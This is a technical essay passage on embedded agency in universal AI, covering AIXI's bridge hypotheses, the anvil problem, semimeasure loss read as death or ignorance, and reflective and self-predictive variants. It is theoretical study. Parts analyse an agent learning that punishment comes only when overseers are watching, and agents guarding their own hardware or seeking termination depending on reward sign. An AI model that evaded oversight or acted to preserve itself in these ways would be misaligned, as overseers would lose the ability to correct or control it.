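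An embedded agent can't compute its whole world, so Soares expected a solution to need a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. He judged that no satisfactory theory existed in 2015.

Acting raises further problems, which Soares illustrates with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action *P* takes one prize, and action *X* cracks the box open and takes all ten. Working out how to do *X* requires an enormous calculation, and the box destroys its contents if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. The reward therefore depends on how hard the agent thinks as well as on what it does. AIXI's environments receive only actions, so none of them can represent this game. Scoring an agent in the game would require finding it in the world and determining what it could have done. If both the agent and the world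 are deterministic, it is unclear what "would have happened" if the agent had given a different output.

An agent's goals also need a separate link to its model of the world. Soares imagines scoring an agent by how much diamond it makes, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Someone then has to find the atoms in the agent's model, which may describe reality in terms of quantum mechanics and have no list of atoms.

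### The privileged observer

A Cartesian reasoner still has some form of bridge. If a program in the universal prior predicts the robot's images by simulating physics, it has to end with code that finds the camera in the simulation and reads off the pixels. That code is the bridge, and it adds to the program's length. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

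A Cartesian reasoner's hypotheses describe its own observations, which undermines the usual reason for preferring short hypotheses. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) points out that scientists call a theory simple when its equations for particles, fields or strings are simple. Equations for the colours at each point on a person's retina would be extremely complicated. A Cartesian reasoner applies Occam's razor to this second kind of description, although the success of science supports applying it to the first.

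Kosoy and Appel's main example is a towel thrown over a camera. Let *H* be ordinary physics together with the robot's bridge. Let *H*′ be the same, except that once every pixel goes black, the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a new value. In a Cartesian language, the length of *H*′ is at most about

$$\ell(H') \approx \ell(H) + \ell(\text{“all pixels are 0”}) + \ell(\text{“the constant becomes 1”})$$

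If the two additions take 12 and 8 bits, *H*′ has about a millionth of the prior weight of *H*. The event takes few bits to describe because the hypothesis is already stated in terms of pixels.

A physicist who wrote *H*′ as a law of nature would have to describe the same event in terms of fields or particles. The law would have to say which lump of matter is the camera and which of its states count as black. In a grid of 10⁶⁰ tiles, pointing to one typical tile takes about 200 bits. Even if the rest still took only 20, *H*′ would have 2⁻²²⁰ of the weight of *H*. (In Cai's grid of nine tiles, pointing to a tile takes just over three bits, so Cai's privilege is slight.)

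No amount of experience with an uncovered lens will reduce that millionth, because *H* and *H*′ predict the same images until the towel lands. Many variants of *H*′, such as ones in which electrons get heavier or gravity reverses, also have their own shares of the prior. The first towel would refute many of these, but not those in which the change requires the camera to be black for an hour. Kosoy and Appel conclude that agents like AIXI would be highly uncertain about the consequences of events that are simple to observe. How uncertain they would be depends on the programming language and how many short variants it allows.

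Separating the bridge from the physics removes this problem only if the laws can't refer to the bridge. Otherwise a law could reuse the description of the camera with almost no extra bits. Kosoy and Appel notice a similar difficulty with goals. If a hypothesis about physics includes a translation into the things an agent values, such as paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles when all the paperclips are red.

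Kosoy and Appel also consider the objection that bridges are easy to learn, because a bridge's length limits how much Solomonoff induction can lose by not knowing it from the start. They answer that practical learning can take far longer than description length suggests. For example, an agent might earn a reward only by entering the right password. A password of 20 binary digits takes 20 bits to describe, but an agent that tries the roughly one million possibilities one by one will need half a million attempts on average. Kosoy and Appel add that a Cartesian agent initially finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in space as that it is a robot, since a bridge to the dust is about as hard to specify. Rare mistakes can also matter a great deal, particularly if somebody else can arrange for a false hypothesis to have a simple bridge.

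### Doing without bridge hypotheses

Wei Dai and other readers replied to Bensinger that updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids bridge hypotheses entirely. An agent using UDT chooses a policy in advance instead of revising its beliefs as percepts arrive. Roughly, the robot's program would consider many possible worlds, including one where the camera on a real road feeds images to *G* and one where the simulator does. For each policy, it would work out what would happen in every world if *G* followed that policy. Any run of *G* that receives the image of an empty road outputs the policy's entry for an empty road. The program never has to infer the state of the world from the image, so it doesn't seem to need a belief about how the two correspond.

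Bensinger answered that UDT eliminates bridge hypotheses by eliminating all updatable hypotheses, but said he didn't understand UDT well enough to judge whether it solved the problem. He argued more generally that an agent that learns needs both incoming data and beliefs for the data to change. Without a bridge between them, Cai would collect its colours but never use them to change its beliefs. He also argued that an agent can represent its percepts and the physical world in different ways even though both are part of the same natural world.

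This is a good argument that agents which update need bridges, but a defender of UDT can accept it, because UDT replaces updating with a separate entry for each history. A more serious difficulty is that a UDT agent has to recognise the places where its program occurs.

To do that, the agent must first know its own program. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that their theory makes this assumption too. Humans couldn't have started with this knowledge. Bensinger notes that Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood, and that people discovered what brains do by opening the heads of others who looked like them.

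The agent also needs a criterion for when a physical process runs the program, including whether a rewritten program that always gives the same answers should count. Such a criterion would also provide much of the bridge. Suppose a chip runs *G* when high voltages count as 1. If high voltages count as 0 instead, every AND gate becomes an OR gate, so the chip will usually be running some other program. Recognising *G* therefore also helps the agent determine how voltages encode its input. As Kosoy described this approach to Filan, the agent searches a possible universe for places where its source code is running, and it should expect to see the inputs found there if that universe is real.

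*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* assumes that bridges which look for computations are more complex than bridges which refer directly to physical states. That needn't bias the agent's choice between theories of physics. If the criterion for what counts as running the program is a fixed part of the agent, it adds the same length to every theory. But a fixed criterion is also an axiom supplied by the designers, although a more general one than a table of voltages. If they required each item in the program's memory to stay in one physical place, the program would wrongly conclude that it isn't running in the robot, because the robot's computer moves its data around. No image from the camera could correct the mistake.

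## How AIXI represents the end of its own computation

AIXI has no bridge hypothesis about which physical states would end its percepts. According to the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. He expected the same of AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs of limited length and running time. AIXI is uncomputable, so the scenario applies to it only if we imagine hardware with unlimited computing power.

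### The anvil problem

The argument has five premises:

1. None of the programs that serve as AIXI's hypotheses computes AIXI's own choices. (Two variants, joint AIXI and reflective AIXI, give up this premise.)
2. AIXI's formula takes for granted that the same maximisation will pick every future action, whatever happens in the environment.
3. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which an anvil stops or alters its computation. Its hypotheses disagree only about which percepts would follow the impact.
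4. AIXI avoids an action only if it expects more reward from another one.
5. AIXI has never received a percept after the destruction of its hardware, so its data give it no particular reason to expect low rewards then.

So AIXI has no evident reason to keep an anvil off its hardware. Yudkowsky's prediction is stronger, because it also requires AIXI to give enough weight to some hypothesis in which the anvil increases its reward. Bensinger (2014) imagines such a hypothesis in *The Problem with AIXI*. If grit on the lens has blurred AIXI's images in the past, AIXI might expect to see better once the camera is smashed.

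The fifth premise is the easiest to attack, since an agent can learn from damage that doesn't destroy it. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, makes this objection. Xia suggests that engineers hold a magnet to one of AIXI's fuses to slow its right arm, and argues that after enough such injuries AIXI would have an accurate model of its hardware. The engineers could also lower its reward whenever it started to lift an anvil. Xia argues that because AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, it should recognise a ninth danger after eight that led to punishment.

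Bensinger gives three answers. First, AIXI would learn what its programmers punish, so it wouldn't mind a danger it expected them to overlook. Second, it would learn to fear brief punishments but not an endless run of zero rewards, and might jump off a cliff to find out whether there was a large reward at the bottom. Third, it would notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button. If left alone at the cliff edge, it would test whether punishments still came and find that they didn't. Xia proposes much larger punishments, but to match the loss of all future reward, they might have to be so large that fear of them would govern everything AIXI did.

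These answers are good objections to relying on a punishment button. They have less force against learning from the injuries themselves, because a damaged arm slows down without anyone pressing a button. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue proposed a case without a button. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines in different cities, which share their data. Whenever one is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city, and it loses any rewards it was earning there. A short hypothesis that covers all these losses would predict that AIXI will earn nothing anywhere once the last machine is destroyed. AIXI would then guard that machine, even though it might expect to see black images forever afterward.

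Bensinger's point about memory is harder to answer. Even if AIXI had a sensor that scanned its own memory cells, it would still assume that its future choices will follow from its present memories. It could predict the sensor's readings perfectly and never conclude that scrambling the cells would change its later decisions. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, offers a partial reply in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*. If tampering makes AIXI's limbs do something other than what it chose, AIXI will learn that the environment can interfere with its limbs. That explanation would be wrong, but AIXI could still learn to avoid the tampering.

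### Programs that stop printing

Xia's last proposal is to add programs that halt to AIXI's hypotheses, so that AIXI can predict that the machine supplying its experiences will stop. Bensinger replies that such a program will always be longer than some program that prints the same history and then continues. He compares AIXI to someone who has been burned and cut in implausible ways while making toast. These injuries give the person little reason to think that the universe will cease to exist at the next attempt.

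*Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* points out that this discussion overlooks programs that never halt but eventually stop printing. The universal prior already includes them, and they are the reason it is a semimeasure. AIXI can't remove them from its list, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will keep printing.

Suppose that three programs fit everything the delivery robot has seen, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the robot crosses the road, one of them prints an image of a clear road, another prints an image of a cyclist, and the program with weight 0.1 prints nothing. The probabilities of the next percept then add up to 0.9. In general, the loss after history *h* and action *a* is

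$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

where ν is the agent's belief and the sum covers every possible percept *e*. The mathematics doesn't determine what the missing 0.1 means, or what it should be worth to an agent that is deciding whether to cross.

### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the semimeasure loss at each step as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. The agent can't act again until it receives a new percept, so if none arrives, the agent never acts again, and they think it is natural to call this death.

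They also consider a more familiar model of death, a state that the agent can't leave and in which it receives the same percept for ever. To connect the two models, they turn any environment μ into a second one, μ′, which assigns μ's missing probability to a special death percept that carries a reward of 0 and repeats at every later step. They prove that every policy has the same value in both environments. This is because a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities. The death percept adds only zeros to this sum, and every other percept has the same probability in μ′ as in μ. An agent whose belief is a semimeasure therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody specified that reward.

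Subtracting the same amount from every reward can change whether the agent seeks death, because the value of death stays at 0 while its other options get worse. Normally the subtraction would make no difference, because all the options would get worse together. Suppose the robot earns 0.7 per step by driving and could end its percepts for certain by steering into a canal. With rewards between 0 and 1, the canal is the worst option. If the engineers subtract 1 from every reward, driving earns −0.3 per step and the canal becomes the best option. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its true environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. They suggest that designers could use this to make an agent that destroys itself once it becomes competent enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous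 too.

AIXI doesn't know its true environment, and surviving makes it more confident that it is safe. For example, a risky environment might have a 10% loss at every step, while a safe one makes the same predictions except that it distributes the missing 10% among the possible percepts. Each percept multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9, so if the odds start even, they are about 1 to 100 after 44 steps. No percept can raise them, because only the agent's death would favour the risky environment. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, and prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to zero along the history it experiences, even if the risk is real.

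They find the result counterintuitive, but each update is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Fewer than 1% of agents in the risky environment would reach step 44, while all agents in the safe one would. If the two environments were equally common, about 99% of the agents that reached that step would be in the safe one. The rest would be badly mistaken about the next step.

Surviving reassures AIXI only about risks it has taken. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal. It comes to believe that it will live forever, without ruling out that jumping would kill it.

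### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is just as natural to interpret the loss as ignorance. On this reading, a program that stops producing output has failed to make a prediction, and the world may continue. The agent's belief is then a credal set, which they call the core, containing every probability distribution *p* such that *p*(*A*) is at least ν(*A*) for each event *A*. In the robot's case, a member of the core must give the clear road at least 0.5 and the cyclist at least 0.4, but it can put the remaining 0.1 on any percept.

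To value an action under this belief, they use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value. For a function *f* that gives the total reward of each complete history, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db + \int_{-\infty}^0 \big[\nu(f\ge b)-\nu(\Omega)\big]\,db$$

Here Ω is the set of all complete histories, ν(Ω) is 1, and ν(*f* ≥ *b*) is the probability that ν definitely assigns to a total reward of at least *b*. The formula adds up these probabilities over every level *b* above zero, then subtracts the amount by which they fall short of 1 at every level below zero. For an ordinary probability distribution, this gives the usual expected value. For these semimeasures, it gives the lowest expected value under any member of the core, so an agent that maximises it follows the worst-case rule.

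Suppose only the robot's next reward matters, and the possible rewards are −10, 1 and 2. Waiting at the kerb earns 1 for certain. Crossing earns 2 with probability 0.9, whether the road is clear or there is a cyclist, and the remaining 0.1 of probability is not assigned to any outcome.

If the missing probability represents death, it contributes nothing, so crossing is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the robot should cross. If it represents ignorance, the reward levels from 0 to 2 still contribute 1.8, but at every level between −10 and 0, ν guarantees a probability of only 0.9, which is 0.1 short of 1. Over those ten units, the shortfall subtracts 1, so crossing is worth 0.8 and the robot should wait. The core gives the same answer, because its most pessimistic member assigns the missing 0.1 to the reward of −10, and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8.

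The table repeats the calculation with 10 added to every reward.

| Possible rewards | Waiting | Crossing, if the gap is death | Crossing, if the gap is ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, 1, 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0, 11, 12 | 11 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

Under the death reading, the shift reverses the robot's choice. Under the ignorance reading, both options gain 10 and the robot waits with or without the shift, because the shift applies to the worst possible reward too. The two readings agree in the bottom row, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that they always agree when the lowest possible reward is 0. AIXI's rewards usually run from 0 to 1, so the choice of reading makes no difference for the standard agent.

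Assuming the worst can make an agent less careful. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but first has an even chance of ending the sequence. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. If the end of the sequence is read as death, with no further reward, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3. The Choquet value instead assumes the worst possible continuation, which still gives a reward of 1 at every step because that is the lowest reward in this environment. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3, so an agent that uses the Choquet value chooses action 2 despite the risk.

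One technical argument for the ignorance reading is that, under fairly mild conditions, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below with ever better estimates. This isn't generally possible on the death reading once rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Another option is to normalise, ignoring the silent programs and scaling up the rest until their predictions add up to 1. In the original example, crossing would then be worth the full 2, and the robot would cross.

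### Silent programs and broken hardware

Neither reading solves the anvil problem unless programs tend to stop printing when the hardware breaks. If a program predicts the robot's images by simulating physics, its output after an anvil flattens the camera depends on how it finds the pixels. If it looks at a fixed region of space, it will print whatever is there, perhaps darkness. If it searches the simulated world for a working camera, it may search for ever and print nothing. Both versions fit the robot's earlier images equally well, so some probability may well be lost to programs that print nothing after the anvil falls, but there is no obvious reason to expect most of it to be lost.

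Programs can also stop producing output when nothing has gone wrong. A program that stops after exactly a million images takes few bits to specify, so AIXI gives some weight to the images ending there, even if the robot is parked safely in a garage. A program that stops the first time every pixel is black is also short, so AIXI gives some weight to the images ending when a towel covers the lens.

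In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth allows that a stuck program can be viewed as death and that AIXI may sometimes consider this outcome likely. But in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the later paper, he writes that the death interpretation has not been "sufficiently justified". Wyeth and Hutter also know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. The ignorance reading doesn't need such an argument, but it gives AIXI no particular reason to link the gap with anvils. Under this reading, a gap can be as bad as the worst possible history. Death is also the worst outcome in infra-Bayesian physicalism, but because of a restriction on what the agent can value.

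Even a program that halted at the right moment would misrepresent the end of AIXI's computation. In a comment on his dialogue, Bensinger says that a halting program doesn't so much predict a world without AIXI as predict the end of everything, including AIXI. An agent that cares only about its own future rewards might not notice the difference, but one that wanted its parcels delivered after its destruction would need to predict what happens to them.

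The gap also can't represent the loss of one copy among several. Suppose the robot and the simulator are running the same program on the same images when an anvil destroys the robot. The simulator then shows its copy another image of an empty road. That copy's sequence of percepts continues, and a program that predicted the image was correct, although one of the two runs has ended. AIXI has beliefs about only a single sequence of percepts, so it can assign a probability to the sequence stopping but not to fewer machines receiving it.

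## Versions of AIXI that are part of their environment

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of them can contain it. Making the environments more powerful doesn't help by itself. If they can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts, then an agent that weighs up all of these environments needs a stronger oracle than theirs. Demski and Garrabrant describe an endless series of machine types in which each type can answer questions about the types before it, but not the same kind of questions about itself. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the best predictor for any deterministic oracle is harder to compute than that oracle allows.

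For the same reason, AIXI can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call this a fundamental flaw, because other equally powerful systems are important in the real world.

### Predicting actions together with percepts

The smallest change is to stop treating actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter define a variant, joint AIXI, whose hypotheses print actions as well as percepts. It applies the universal prior ξ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, it conditions on that action as if it had just watched itself act:

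$$\xi(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \frac{\xi(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

Here *h* is the history so far, *a*ₜ is the action under consideration, and *e*ₜ is a possible next percept. Joint AIXI then plans ahead as AIXI does, using these probabilities.

Suppose the delivery robot has two equally likely hypotheses. In one, the road is clear and the robot drives with probability 0.9. In the other, a lorry is coming and the robot drives with probability 0.1. When joint AIXI considers driving, its probability for a clear road rises to 0.9, and when it considers stopping, the probability falls to 0.1. AIXI's probability would stay at 0.5 in both cases. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory. Updating on its own action is sensible if its past choices did reflect the traffic, but driving doesn't cause the road to be clear.

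Wyeth and Hutter examine joint AIXI in a very simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, where the only percept is a reward equal to the action. AIXI learns this quickly because a short program on its list always predicts the reward correctly. The total probability AIXI gives to the correct sequence of rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, the total probability joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards tends to zero.

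The proof uses a construction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which the choice of each action depends on the predictor's forecasts. According to Kusum, the predictor gives the correct bit a probability well below 1 at infinitely many steps, even though that bit has matched the previous one every time.

Normalising the forecasts at each step fixes this. If the universal prior gives the correct reward probability 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001, with the rest missing, the normalised probability of the correct reward is about 0.999. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the agent's predictions then converge on the correct percepts in any deterministic environment it considers, as long as the percepts keep coming. The original failure must therefore come from missing probability rather than a persistent belief in the wrong reward. If the missing probability represents death, as Martin and colleagues proposed,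 joint AIXI would keep expecting a substantial chance of dying in a harmless environment.

Both theorems treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. Wyeth and Hutter do this because joint AIXI's choices, like AIXI's, are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so the usual guarantees don't cover them. The harmful sequence of actions isn't computable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose it, so the failure may never happen in practice. But the positive result must also hold for every sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter proved it only for deterministic environments and did not bound how long learning takes.

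They also mention a compromise in which each hypothesis takes the actions into account but gains or loses weight only according to how well it predicts percepts. This mixture always assigns the percepts at least a constant fraction of the probability that AIXI's beliefs assign them, so it does learn the copying environment.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine *M* output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where *M* can flip coins and use the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) prove in *Reflective Oracles* that such oracles exist, even though a machine can query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of the answer.

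Suppose *M* queries an oracle about whether *M* will output 1 with probability greater than 1/3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because *M* would never output 1, and one that always answered no would be wrong because *M* would always output 1. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the query, here 1/3. It can therefore answer yes with probability 2/3, because *M* then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/3.

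An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions with a single question. Suppose that driving has an expected utility of 0.8 and waiting has one of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a machine *E* that simulates both choices and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{drive}) - u(\text{wait}) + 1}{2}$$

On average this is (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6. The agent asks the oracle whether *E* outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and drives if the answer is yes. The simulated world may contain other agents that query the oracle about this one. If two agents each tried to run the other's program, neither would finish, but the oracle's answers are consistent with one another without anyone running the simulations.

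Fallenstein and colleagues built reflective versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI in which the agent and every environment it considers are machines with an oracle. An environment can therefore contain the agent.

Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth: each player gives some probability to the strategies the others actually follow. It is hard to satisfy when all the players are choosing their best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed time, or until somebody defects, and to defect from then on. The best response is always another strategy of the same kind. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies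 the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider. Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and also the best policies for a wide range of beliefs about that class.

They also prove that a program can approximate one such oracle with guesses that converge, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. A reflective oracle therefore can't be used to find out which programs halt, because its random answers obscure too much information. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate than anyone has shown AIXI to be. The model still gives the agent unlimited computing power, which they regard as its main limitation.

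An agent that includes itself in its hypothesis class can still make bad decisions. According to Leike and colleagues, a reflective agent that acts optimally by its own beliefs may avoid risks forever and so never discover that those beliefs are wrong. They get better results with Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts as if it were true. If all the agents do this, they eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only its own strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller proof and extends the construction to more than two possible symbols.

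A reflective oracle also fixes joint prediction. Kusum considers a hypothesis that follows the environment's rule for percepts and copies the predictor's own forecasts for actions. A reflective predictor can include such a hypothesis, whereas an ordinary universal predictor's forecasts are too hard to compute to appear inside one of its own hypotheses. The reflective predictor's total loss can exceed this hypothesis's by only a limited amount. Since the two differ only about percepts, the predictor must learn to predict percepts however the actions are chosen. The result also covers environments with random percepts, for which the question remains open without a reflective oracle.

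Kusum's bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the rule, plus a constant. If these add up to 20 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the correct probability by more than 0.1 is at most

$$\frac{20\ln 2}{2\times 0.1^2} \approx 693$$

### Agents that predict their own choices

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduce in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, treats its future behaviour as something to predict, whereas AIXI takes it for granted. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment, ξ, and another about its own policy, ζ, and it chooses

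$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where *Q* is the expected reward, according to both mixtures, of taking action *a* now and then behaving as ζ predicts. A person who considers how often they are likely to go before joining a gym is reasoning in a similar way. Each choice is one more observation for ζ, so as the agent's behaviour improves, its predictions of that behaviour improve too.

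Catt and colleagues were mainly interested in replacing computationally intensive planning with learning. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. They also prove that the value of Self-AIXI's policy approaches that of AIXI's if Self-AIXI's real policy is among the policies it considers and Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". The second condition roughly means that its estimates for actions it doesn't take aren't too far wrong.

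They didn't provide a large class of policies that meets the first condition, but Wyeth and colleagues constructed one with a reflective oracle. The second condition is more doubtful. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) argues that it practically assumes the conclusion, and gives an example. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and can easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim. An agent that gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming would value the jump at 0.4, so it would stay where it is and never find out that it would have swum once in the water.

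This lack of self-trust can be useful. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves in those rooms and avoid them. This partly addresses the anvil problem, because the agent can learn from milder damage that physical events affect its later choices.

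Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines this one-step planning with joint prediction and a reflective oracle. Wyeth shows that this agent's beliefs are the same as Self-AIXI's up to a constant factor if Self-AIXI's two mixtures also use the oracle. Agents that start with either separate or joint beliefs about themselves and the world can therefore learn whether the two are connected. Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices would act almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken.

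### When an action is evidence about other agents

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply joint prediction to worlds with many agents. Their agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which specifies the agent's policy and its environment, including any other agents. A universe may be shorter to describe if its agents are alike. If the robot's program takes 10,000 bits, two unrelated programs of that length take about 20,000, but two copies take only 10,000 plus a short instruction to run the program again. A universal prior favors shorter descriptions, so the agent expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings before it has any data. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

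This changes what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's move as independent of its own always expects to gain a point by defecting. But if the agent thinks the other will make the same move with probability *r*, it expects 3*r* points from cooperating and 4 − 3*r* from defecting, so cooperating is better if *r* is above 2/3. The argument works for agents that merely think alike, with identical copies that have the same information as an extreme case.

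Reflective oracles alone don't make agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the agents have the same source code. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents use causal decision theory, so they play a Nash equilibrium and both defect.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to ensure that their agents' hypotheses include the true universe. They prove that the agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Those beliefs could still be mistaken. Meulemans and colleagues separately define an "embedded equilibrium", in which the agents respond to their true similarities.

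An agent that becomes nearly certain of its own choice also has trouble evaluating the alternatives. If the robot has read its source code and is almost sure that it will stop, "I drive" is mainly evidence of a hardware fault, so the robot evaluates driving by what it expects to happen when a broken robot drives. Wyeth points out that self-reflective AIXI never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so the calculation is always defined, but he doesn't settle what happens as the probability gets close to zero.

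### An agent made of bits

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, depart furthest from AIXI. They first let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory, while an outside machine still runs the code. Then they remove the outside machine, so that the environment runs the agent as well. One can picture the environment as a computer with several memory tapes, one of which contains the agent. The computer reads and writes this tape like any other. The value of the tape's contents up to time *t* is

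$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π₁ is the string of bits that the programmers first write on the tape, and πₜ is the tape's contents at time *t*. The distribution ρ describes how the environment changes the tape, *u* is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the importance of step *t*. The best agent is the initial string with the highest value among those up to a fixed length. This length limit applies only to the initial string, so the agent can grow afterwards if the environment permits.

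In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the environment is a grid of cells and the agent is a patch of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". Patterns moving in from outside can destroy the heart. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Suppose each of the next ten steps has a weight of 0.1 and later steps have none. An agent that stays still has an even chance of losing its heart after three steps and otherwise keeps it for all ten, so its value is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Another agent avoids the moving patterns but falls apart and loses its heart after eight steps, so its value is higher, at 0.8.

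The formula has no actions or percepts, and no choices after the first step. Orseau and Ring accept that only the programmers really choose anything, and add that the programmers are part of the environment too. Their formula also avoids the problem of self-reference, because a string may or may not contain a model of itself, and the measure gives a higher score to whichever works better in the environment.

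Wyeth and Hutter grant that this formula seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but object that it makes too few assumptions to be a convincing theory of intelligence. The objection seems right for an agent wondering whether it is running, because the formula gives no rule for how the winning string should form beliefs. It ranks strings by their consequences under ρ, which the programmers have to supply. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know far too little about ρ. They also leave open which part of the computation is the agent and where its boundary lies.

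### Zero copies, one copy or several

The table compares how the five proposals would represent different numbers of running copies.

| Proposal | No copies | One copy | Several copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | The sequence of actions and percepts stops | One sequence | Only through their effects on that sequence |
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts continue, perhaps as blank images | An agent at a given place in the environment | Other agents in the environment |
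| Self-AIXI | Depends on the environments it considers | One policy in one environment | Part of the environment, with no initial link to its own policy |
| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | Probably as in reflective AIXI | One policy in a universe | Other agents whose behaviour is correlated with its own |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | The pattern disappears and the environment continues | A pattern on the tape | Several patterns, if the utility function recognises them |

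Reflective AIXI is worse than AIXI at representing its own death. When programs stop printing, a reflective oracle assigns their probability to percepts, so no missing probability is left to represent death. If a program with a weight of 0.1 prints nothing after the robot crosses the road, the oracle assigns that 0.1 to percepts the robot might see. The agent can still consider a world in which its hardware breaks, but a hypothesis about that world must keep supplying percepts after the agent has ceased to exist.

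Location becomes a problem when an agent has several copies. In *Reflective Oracles*, the agent evaluates an action by simulating what would happen if one marked component of the world produced that output. If the world contains two copies of the agent, either could be the marked component, and the theory gives no rule for choosing between the two resulting simulations. The oracle can also make identical copies act differently, because it randomizes each answer separately. If two robots running copies of the agent must each choose between two single-robot charging bays, deterministic copies with the same history would always choose the same bay. With a reflective oracle, each copy chooses at random, and they end up in different bays half the time.

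Roughly speaking, reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle, and Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence solve self-prediction but leave the agent's location open. Joint AIXI also leaves location open, and it doesn't solve self-prediction, since its own choices are still too hard for its hypotheses to compute. Space-time embedded intelligence gives the agent a physical location but doesn't require it to predict anything.

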